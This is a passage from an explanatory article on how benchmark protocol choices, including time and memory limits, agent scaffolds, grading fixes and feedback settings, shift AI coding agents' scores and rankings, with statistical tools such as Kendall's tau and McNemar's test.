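The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Over ten runs of each of 227 problems, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below three points until evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings.

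### Time limits

More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. Some of these would have failed anyway, so Buchanan and colleagues also tested several models with up to 32 times the usual limit. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own software for running models. Most of Codex's apparent advantage came from speed, since the longer limit closed the gap for GPT-5.4 and reduced it from 30 points to five for GPT-5.4 mini.

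Evaluators must also decide how to score unfinished work. SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows 50 minutes per task and grades whatever code exists at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline in 78 runs and passed in 65 of them. Counting all 78 as failures would lower its score from 94.9 to 84.8 percent.

In the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8 percent of runs reached the five-hour time limit. A limit that few runs reach can still affect scores, because it can change how a model plans its work. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours, although no run reached its limit and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked equally long and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

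The time limit can determine which model leads. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time upward. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by ten points at the full limit.

Time limits are part of the test in Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that after an agent called OB-1 was run with altered limits, the organizers asked its developers to resubmit results using the correct ones. OB-1 regained first place, so the altered limits had not determined the ranking in that case.

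### Errors and choices

A critic could object that not all these conditions are protocol choices, because a defective grader is an error that evaluators should correct, unlike a speed threshold, which is a legitimate decision about what to measure.

A score that depends on the test that rejected "Sample.app" should be replaced, because that test did not represent another useful definition of success. But speed thresholds of 0.3 and 1.0 can both be reasonable, because some developers need any working program and others need one at least as fast as the old one. Time limits can also be deliberate. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first solution and gradually improving one are different abilities.

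However, there is more than one way to correct a task whose instructions and tests disagree. Dan and colleagues revise the instructions and never alter a test to match them, arguing that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues more often revise the test so that it accepts any correct solution, because additional instructions can give away part of the answer. Either method removes the error, but the repaired tasks may differ in difficulty.

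A legitimate choice can also become an error at an extreme setting. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, eight tasks had resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Those limits were defects, because a limit is a legitimate choice about how much to reward efficiency only if every valid solution can finish within it. In CUDABeaver, a threshold of 0 is defensible for a program that gives wrong results, but not for one that is correct and merely slow.

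These conditions differ in whether old runs remain usable after a change. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has required new runs when the tasks or resources change, but only regrading when the tests change. Changing a speed threshold also requires only regrading. An evaluator can apply several thresholds to the same saved programs with little extra work, so there is no need to publish a score for only one. Changing the time or memory limits requires new runs, because the model may work differently under different limits.

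## The software around the model

Many of the protocol choices described so far are made together in the software around the model. To fix a bug in a real software project, a language model works inside a program called a scaffold, or harness, and the two together form an agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic around a model.

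The scaffold determines which actions the model can take, how much of each tool's output it sees, how many earlier rounds stay in its input, and when a run ends. It can also determine the number of attempts. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one, so a score that looks like pass@1 may reflect more than one attempt. Evaluators who switch scaffolds change many of these settings at once, so they can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered.

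### Why agents need a scaffold

HumanEval needs almost no surrounding software, because the task fits in one message and the answer in another. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a fault and has to find and fix it somewhere in a large project. A language model only produces text, so other software has to open the files and run the commands:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools.
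2. The model replies with an action, such as a command that searches the project for a function's name.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the conversation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model declares that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.
5. The evaluator runs the tests on the changed project.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop of this kind. The model takes one action at a time, using a command line and two tools for editing files, and after each turn the scaffold shows it how many tokens remain. The budget is 2 million new tokens plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

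### One tool or many

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line. The older SWE-agent adds a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool, and an editor that checks each change for errors. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes two products with more features, Claude Code and OpenCode. Both have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, send the model long instructions, and condense the conversation when it grows too long. A mini-SWE-agent run stops when the conversation no longer fits in the model's input.

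Suppose the fault is on line 740 of a 2,000-line file. A model with only a command line may print the entire file, which then stays in the conversation, or just the lines around the fault. A viewer that shows 100 lines at a time removes that choice. If the model's correction lacks a bracket, SWE-agent's editor reports the error immediately, while on a command line the error appears only when the model runs the program.

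Additional tools help only if the model can use them. When Brand and Denain ran models with SWE-agent's tools, some models often failed tasks because they did not call the tools correctly. Brand and Denain add that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than for others.

A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the model adds little to the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result by itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8.

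In one experiment, seven models submitted identical, fully correct data through this scaffold. When the models had to do the same steps themselves, four still submitted perfect records. GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. In both cases, the grading compared the submitted records with the correct ones, so the scaffold accounts for the change.

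### Reports of large effects

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of a benchmark's setup. It reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Brand and Denain give two older examples. GPT-4o scored 23 percent with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2 percent with Agentless. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33 percent in their own runs, while its developer reported 57.6 percent with Agentless. Because different organizations ran the two DeepSeek tests, the scaffold may not have been the only difference.

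The widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with SWE-agent and with a "generalist" scaffold that they had built to work across several benchmarks. The leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists results on 50 tasks, including these:

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
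| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50% | 2% | 48 |

SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made on this benchmark. Most entries come from a single run, although the benchmark has so few tasks that repeat runs matter. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 percent in one run and 68 percent in another with the same scaffold. Chance could therefore explain the eight-point gap between the scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort, but not gaps of 34 or 48 points.

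A model that solves half of the tasks under one scaffold and almost none under another has probably failed to operate the second scaffold, regardless of its skill at repairing software. GPT-4.1 and o3 show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 scored 44 percent under one scaffold and 2 percent under the other, while o3 scored 46 and 0 percent. Kapoor and colleagues report that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini, which they then fixed. It is unknown whether a similar fault caused the low scores here.

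Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analyzed the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, to which teams submit their own results. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst results was 78 of the 500 tasks, or 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, 29.8 points, with results ranging from 168 to 317 solved tasks across nine scaffolds. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard are within 8.8 points of each other.

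These gaps reflect more than the scaffold. Teams also differ in how long they worked on their entries and how closely they fitted the scaffold to the model, and Liu and colleagues state that their figures are not causal effects. Five combinations of model and scaffold appeared more than once, with a median gap of 27 tasks between the highest and lowest submissions. In the most extreme case, three submissions with the same scaffold name and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Changes that developers make to one scaffold can therefore produce much of the variation that looks like a difference between scaffolds.

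Outside programming, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. They ran three models on 15 tasks with each scaffold. Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by up to four of the 15 tasks (0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another.

The scaffold explained 2.9 percent of the variation in results and the model 0.8 percent. But with only 180 results, chance alone would produce shares of around one percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The results are consistent with large effects on tau-bench but don't establish them.

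### Controlled comparisons

Dan and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. They gave three open models their highest reasoning settings and combined each with mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds that have structured tools for reading, searching and editing, Pi and OpenCode. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and, after the slash, the number solved out of 51 tasks selected as hard:

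| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% / 43 | 96.6% / 44 | 96.4% / 44 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% / 45 | 96.0% / 41 | 97.7% / 45 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% / 29 | 84.1% / 21 | 91.6% / 32 | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, and one significant result in six could easily be luck. Inkling really does do worse with Pi. It solved 64 tasks with mini-SWE-agent that it failed with Pi, and only 27 the other way around.

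Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in all the pass-or-fail results by source. The task explained 32 percent, the model 2.7 percent, the scaffold 0.3 percent, and particular pairings of model and scaffold another 0.4 percent. The remaining 65 percent was unexplained.

The scaffold's small share of the variance understates its effect on scores. Each result is a single pass or fail, which depends mostly on the task and on luck, so even a large difference between models explains little of the variance. Here, the model's share was only 2.7 percent, although average model scores ranged from 88.5 to 97.1 percent. Shares of variance also grow with the square of a difference in points. The scaffold's share was about a ninth of the model's, so its typical effect was about a third as large.

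In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points, while six leading models with the standard scaffold were within 4.9 points of each other. The original benchmark let agents find some of the published fixes, so part of Claude Code's lead could come from looking them up more often, though nobody has shown this.

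They write that their thesis would be wrong if an experiment that varied both the model and the scaffold found that scores varied more between comparable models than between scaffolds. Dan and colleagues' results seem to meet this condition, but mainly because Inkling is weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, the two remaining models differ by 0.9 points on average and the three scaffolds by 0.8, so neither choice made much difference among comparable models on these tasks.

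The experiment by Liu and Han adds a control that most comparisons lack. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and repeated some of the runs with nothing changed. If swapping the scaffold changes a score no more than repeating the run does, the difference is no evidence of a scaffold effect. Four of the models attempted a large set of 445 tasks. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged where a model ran twice with the same scaffold:

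| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 4.3 |

Two runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same scaffold differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points, and its average scores with the three scaffolds differed by no more than that. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the data rule out a difference of more than five points. On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, as did repeating a run with the same scaffold.

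Some pairings of model and scaffold still showed real effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. Its answers sometimes hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode does not ask the model to continue from where it stopped. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better with OpenCode on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 14 points. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would misjudge how OpenCode affects the other.

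Small comparisons can miss effects of this size. Liu and Han estimate that a test on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

### Effects on cost

Scaffolds that produce similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens, but the difference depends on the model. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million with Pi, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold. When Liu and Han priced each run at the vendor's rates, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another.

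They trace the differences to the length of the instructions that accompany every step, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The number of steps has a large effect because the scaffold resends the conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens of conversation in a 20-step run and 820,000 in a 40-step run.

A scaffold with short instructions can therefore cost more than one with long instructions. Suppose a rich scaffold sends 15,000 tokens of instructions at each step and the model finishes in 20 steps, while a minimal one sends 1,000 tokens and the model needs 40 steps. The rich scaffold uses 300,000 tokens for instructions and 210,000 for conversation, or 510,000 in total. The minimal one uses 40,000 for instructions and 820,000 for conversation, or 860,000 in total. The difference in cost would usually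 be smaller than the difference in tokens, because providers charge less for cached text.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most eight points, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold.

That ratio is probably too high. Goose's reported total for Qwen 3.6 Plus works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few for software that resends its instructions and the conversation each time. Vats and Golev say that differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute to the gap.

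Kapoor and colleagues also report that, in a test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and another $171, although their scores differed by only two points. The expensive agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and the cheap one GPT-5, so the ninefold difference in cost reflects the price and behavior of the models as well as the scaffolds.

### Why small and large effects can both be real

A model that already solves 97 percent of tasks can gain at most three points from a better scaffold. This ceiling is part of the reason scores in SWE-Bench Pro V2 vary so little between scaffolds. On the 51 hard tasks, which partly test this explanation, the gap between the best and worst scaffold grew to 22 points for Inkling and eight for Kimi K3, but was only two for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3's eight-point gap amounts to four tasks and could be due to chance.

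The ceiling can't be the whole explanation. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, six of the seven models solved between 22 and 60 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. Which scaffold scored higher varied by model, and averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points.

Older comparisons may also have included scaffolds that were badly suited to the test. In a comparison of five scaffolds that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4 percent with a complete one. An evaluator who had used only the minimal adapter would have blamed the scaffold for a 54-point loss caused by the adapter. A poor fit is the most likely explanation for the generalist scaffold's near-zero scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but this is an inference.

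Differences in how much effort teams put into their entries could account for much of the spread on public leaderboards. The three submissions that rose from 198 to 314 solved tasks are consistent with this. No experiment has separated effort from design. Doing so would require giving several teams the same time to adapt different scaffolds to the same model.

Newer models may need less support. Epoch AI considers scaffolds most important for weaker models, and Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three, had by far the largest spread. Other results don't fit this pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B on the large task set but was less sensitive to the scaffold. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the gap between the same two scaffolds was 24 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 50 tasks, those gaps are too imprecise to show that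 sensitivity increased, but they don't suggest that it fell.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold. One kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the input filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. When the input limit was small, the second version did better on all three coding benchmarks. When the limit was large, the two versions scored about the same on two of the three. Part of a scaffold's benefit is therefore smaller for models that can take in more text.

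Time limits can also cause score differences that look like effects of the scaffold, as happened with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench when it was run with Codex and Terminus-2. This explanation is well tested, but only for that pair of scaffolds.

### Removing tools from a science test

Access to tools can affect a model's score even when the task is only to answer a question. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports a reproduction of MatSciBench, a set of materials science questions, in which o4-mini's score fell from 74 to 38 percent when it lost access to tools. Such questions often require calculations, and a model that can run these in a program avoids arithmetic errors.

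The size of the drop is hard to reconcile with the original results. *MatSciBench* (2025) lists o4-mini at 71.2 percent on questions without images. That row has no tool label, although several other models have separate rows for runs with tools. If o4-mini reached 71.2 percent without tools, their absence can't by itself explain a score of 38 percent. The mix of questions may have contributed, since o4-mini scored only 44.4 percent on those with images. The prompt or the way the software extracted answers may also have differed. The result is good evidence that the setup changed the score, but weaker evidence that the lack of tools caused the whole 36-point drop.

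## Changes in scores and changes in rankings

Someone choosing between models may care more about which one scores higher than about their exact scores. A protocol change that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the ranking the same, but a one-point change in a single model's score can put a different model first. Swing measures how far one model's score moves, so it doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

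### When a protocol change reorders two models

Suppose model A leads model B by g points. A new protocol changes A's score by a points and B's by b points. B overtakes A only if b − a is greater than g. The order therefore depends on how unequally the protocol affects the two models and on how close they were before, as in this invented example:

| Model | First protocol | Second protocol | Swing (points) |
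|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| C | 11% | 10% | 1 |
| D | 10% | 12% | 2 |

A and B have large swings and keep their order. C and D have small swings and trade places.

CUDABeaver's speed threshold resembles the first pair. Raising it from 0 to the default of 0.7 lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.5 points. But GPT-5.4 had been 22.5 points ahead of the next fixer, whose score also fell, by 11 points. Among the six fixers with results for all four protocol choices, only Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B changed order.

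Multiple-choice tests provided early examples of the opposite case. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made minor changes to tests such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. Reordering the options or changing how the model's answer was selected moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the contents of the answer options. Every model tested lost accuracy, but some lost more than others, which can reorder models with similar scores.

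### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings by checking every pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings place the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Without ties, this equals 1 − 2D/P, where D is the number of discordant pairs and P is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

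Li and colleagues calculated tau for six fixers, which form 15 pairs. They compared the default ranking with three others, and the table gives each fixer's place in all four:

| Fixer | Default | Independent attempts | Each fixer's best feedback | Each fixer's best history depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
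| Kimi | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tau against the default | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

With independent attempts, Qwen3.6-Plus falls behind Gemma, Kimi and Qwen3.6-27B, and Kimi overtakes Qwen3.6-27B. Four of the 15 pairs are discordant, so tau is 1 − 8/15 = 0.47. In the feedback column, Kimi passes two fixers, so two pairs are discordant and tau is 1 − 4/15 = 0.73. The history column has three discordant pairs and a tau of 0.60. Each discordant pair lowers tau by 2/15, so a swap between first and second place counts the same as a swap between fourth and fifth.

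GPT-5.4 is first and GLM-4.7 last in every column. Li and colleagues conclude that the protocol mainly affects the middle of the ranking. They also say that the choice between repairs and independent attempts changes scores the least but reorders the models the most.

The first half of that description depends on how one summarizes the swings. The sampling method's largest swing for any fixer was 9.9 points, compared with 8.5 for history depth. Its average swing over the six fixers was the smallest, at 4.1 points compared with 5.4 for history depth. But history depth had four settings and the sampling method had two, and more settings give more chances for a large gap.

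### Ranking the fixers under shared settings

The feedback and history columns rank fixers by their best scores, which come from different protocols. In the feedback column, for example, GPT-5.4's score comes from the raw error text, Kimi's from level L2 and Qwen3.6-27B's from the default templates. That ranking would suit a user who can tune the feedback to each model. Unlike the independent-attempts column, which shows how the leaderboard changes when the evaluator changes the sampling method for every model at once, it doesn't show the effect of changing the feedback for every model. Using best scores also favors fixers that had one lucky run.

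The published scores make it possible to compare all six fixers at the same setting. The table compares the ranking at each setting with the default ranking, counting a tie as neither concordant nor discordant. For the speed thresholds, which cover 200 tasks, it instead uses the ranking at 0.7 on those tasks as the baseline.

| Setting for all six fixers | Discordant pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 4 | 0.47 |
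| No feedback (L0) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Feedback level L1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Feedback level L2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Raw error text (L3*) | 1 | 0.87 |
| One earlier round | 3 | 0.60 |
| Two earlier rounds | 2, and one tie | 0.67 |
| Three earlier rounds | 4 | 0.47 |
| Speed threshold 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Speed threshold 1.0 | 2, and one tie | 0.67 |

Keeping three earlier rounds reorders the fixers as much as switching to independent attempts does, so the sampling method is not clearly the choice that changes the ranking most. The amount of reordering also depends on which setting the evaluator compares with the default. Tau ranges from 0.60 to 0.87 for feedback and from 0.47 to 0.67 for history.

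Last place is less stable than the published rankings suggest, as GLM-4.7 overtakes Qwen3.6-27B in five of these settings, by one to six tasks. GPT-5.4 leads in every published setting. Its narrowest lead on the default set of 213 tasks is eight tasks, when the fixers keep three earlier rounds.

### How much of the reordering could be chance

Under the default protocol, Qwen3.6-27B solved 41 tasks and Kimi solved 40. With independent attempts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 29 and Qwen3.6-Plus solved 28. Each of these one-task differences produces one of the four discordant pairs. If both differences had been reversed, tau would have been 0.73.

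Statisticians describe the precision of a score by its standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the one that a very large set of similar tasks would give. For a share p of n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 20 percent on 213 tasks has a standard error of 2.7 points. The default scores of the four middle fixers are within 4.2 points of each other.

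Li and colleagues recommend treating the order of two models as settled only when the gap between their scores is at least 1.645 times the combined standard error, but they did not calculate this ratio. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap between Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi under the default protocol is about 1.1 times the combined standard error. The other three pairs that changed order were even closer. None of the four pairs therefore had a settled order under the default protocol, although several had a clear gap after changing order.

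Repeating the default protocol would probably reorder the fixers too. If their true scores equal their default scores and randomness between runs has a standard deviation of two points, two runs would order about 1.9 of the 15 pairs differently on average. This gives a tau of roughly 0.75, almost the same as the 0.73 attributed to feedback.

The speed threshold probably avoids most of this noise, because the different thresholds appear to use the same saved programs, while every other choice needs new runs. Part of the threshold's apparent stability may therefore come from how Li and colleagues tested it. Under the default settings, Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B rank in one order on the 200 tasks in the threshold comparison and in the opposite order on all 213. This may be because 32 missing results count as failures for Gemma.

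Three of the four reversals with independent attempts involve Qwen3.6-Plus, which probably scored low in that setting because of the higher temperature. Without this model, only one of the remaining ten pairs changes order, and tau is 0.80.

Tau also depends on which models are included. MiniMax-M2.7, the seventh fixer, ranked last both with repairs and with independent attempts. Including it adds six concordant pairs, so tau rises from 0.47 to 1 − 8/21 = 0.62, although the other six fixers are ordered as before. Li and colleagues report this check and present tau as a description of their group of models. A higher tau in a study with many weak models does not necessarily mean that the order among the strong ones is more stable.

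### Comparing models on the same tasks

Treating two scores as independent usually overstates the uncertainty about their difference. Models on the same benchmark attempt the same tasks, so an easy selection raises both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting the models' results task by task.

Suppose model A solves 60 of 200 tasks and model B solves 48. The strength of the evidence depends on how much their successes overlap:

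| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 44 | 24 |
| Only A solves it | 16 | 36 |
| Only B solves it | 4 | 24 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good | 1% | 16% |

The scores are 30 and 24 percent in both columns. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If the models were equally good, each such task would be equally likely to favor either of them. A split of 16 to 4 would then be unlikely, but a split of 36 to 24 would not be unusual.

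The same reasoning gives the number of tasks that an evaluator needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the usual standard of a test that detects a true difference 80 percent of the time and has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The required number is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the difference between the two success rates and V is the variance of the task-by-task differences. V becomes smaller as the models' results become more correlated. To distinguish scores of 65 and 60 percent, an evaluator needs about 1,470 tasks if the results are uncorrelated and 1,028 if their correlation is 0.3.

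By this formula, CUDABeaver's 213 tasks would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about eight points between models scoring near 20 percent, assuming a correlation of 0.5. No two adjacent models in the default ranking are that far apart.

Large benchmarks can have the same problem. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 11 did not meet the standard. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine neighboring pairs in the top ten also did not meet it, and the count rose to six after allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject. Pairing the two models' results by question reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across the 40 pairs.

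Two models can still differ in accuracy when their scores are too close to rank them with confidence. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. This result is too weak to support a firm ranking, though more questions could settle the order.

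A single error bar for each model can't replace these comparisons because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the uncertainty of a score difference depends on which two models are compared. Two models with wide error bars may still have a clear order if they solve mostly the same tasks and one of them has nearly all the remaining successes.

### What repeated runs add

A score depends partly on which tasks the evaluator happened to choose and which answers the model happened to give. Adding tasks reduces the noise from both sources, while repeating runs reduces only the noise from the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example with HumanEval's 164 tasks in which averaging repeated answers reduces the paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. Averaging helps more when more of the original noise comes from the answers.

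Running 213 tasks five times produces 1,065 results, but these cover only 213 tasks, and repeated answers to one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group, and advises evaluators to publish the paired differences between models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that ignore the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

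Repeated runs also give a baseline for tau. If two runs of the same protocol have a tau of 0.8, a tau of 0.8 between two different protocols is not evidence that the choice of protocol changed the ranking. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline for PAIR-Bench, a benchmark of 440 faulty Python programs.

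In PAIR-Bench, a model tries to repair a program and then receives up to ten hints. After each failure, software groups the failing hidden tests by the kind of error and selects the largest group that still needs work. A second model writes a hint about that group. The first hint describes only a symptom, such as an output that is too large. The next hint is more detailed if the repair fails and less detailed if it succeeds. At the sixth and most detailed level, the hint suggests how to change the program.

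Le and colleagues ran eight models three times with these controlled hints and three times with hints that the second model wrote without such restrictions. Averaged over four measures of repair, tau between runs was 0.982 with controlled hints and 0.905 with unrestricted ones. For the share of programs fully repaired, tau was 1.00 and 0.86. Eight models form 28 pairs, so 0.86 means that two runs with unrestricted hints disagreed on the order of two pairs on average.

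Controlled hints also reduced the average standard deviation of that share from 1.46 to 0.24 points. This more stable protocol was harder, with lower final scores for all eight models. Le and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are too few to estimate variation precisely. The perfect tau is somewhat surprising, because three models had average scores within 0.4 points of each other.

In a separate check, Le and colleagues changed the number of hints and the model that wrote them. The weakest model's score ranged from 67.5 to 90.2 percent, but the ranking of the three models tested stayed the same, with a tau of 1. This is only limited evidence that rankings are stable, because three models form only three pairs and these three had been chosen from different performance levels. A reversal would have been most likely within a group of three models with nearly equal scores, but the check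 included only one model from that group.

### The top of SWE-bench Verified

Scores at the top of SWE-bench Verified are very close. Liu and colleagues compared the task-by-task results of its 134 public submissions and found that the top two each solved 396 of 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differ on only the remaining 164.

The leading systems also tend to solve the same tasks. In a typical pair among the 16 strongest submissions, the higher-scoring system solved 93.5 percent of the tasks that the other solved. If their successes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 77 percent.

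Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the 29 pairs of neighboring systems in the top thirty and found no significant difference in any pair. The median gap between neighbors was one solved task, although they typically had different outcomes on 61 tasks. Even systems five places apart were too close to distinguish.

The ranking still contains some information, since 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty differed significantly before correction for the number of tests, and 41 did afterward. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the entries into tiers, starting a new tier when an entry is significantly worse than the best one in the current tier. This gives three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries without the correction, and two tiers of 19 and 11 with it. Entries in the same tier may still differ in ability, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that they are equal.

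Removing the tasks that all leading systems solve or all fail widens the gaps between scores but doesn't make the ranking more certain. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty systems solved, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. McNemar's test still showed no significant difference between any two neighboring systems, because it already excluded tasks on which both had the same result. For the typical pair among the leaders, a significant result would require about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones.

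The same method can separate neighboring systems when their scores differ more. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, scores ranged from 0.2 to 52.6 percent, and the method separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs. The analysis of both sets uses one run per submission, so it omits variation between runs, which would make close rankings even less certain.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that leaderboards show this uncertainty as a range of plausible ranks, so a model might be listed as second to seventh instead of fourth. The paper recommends publishing the scores as well, since ranks alone don't show how far apart the models are.

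### Changing several choices together

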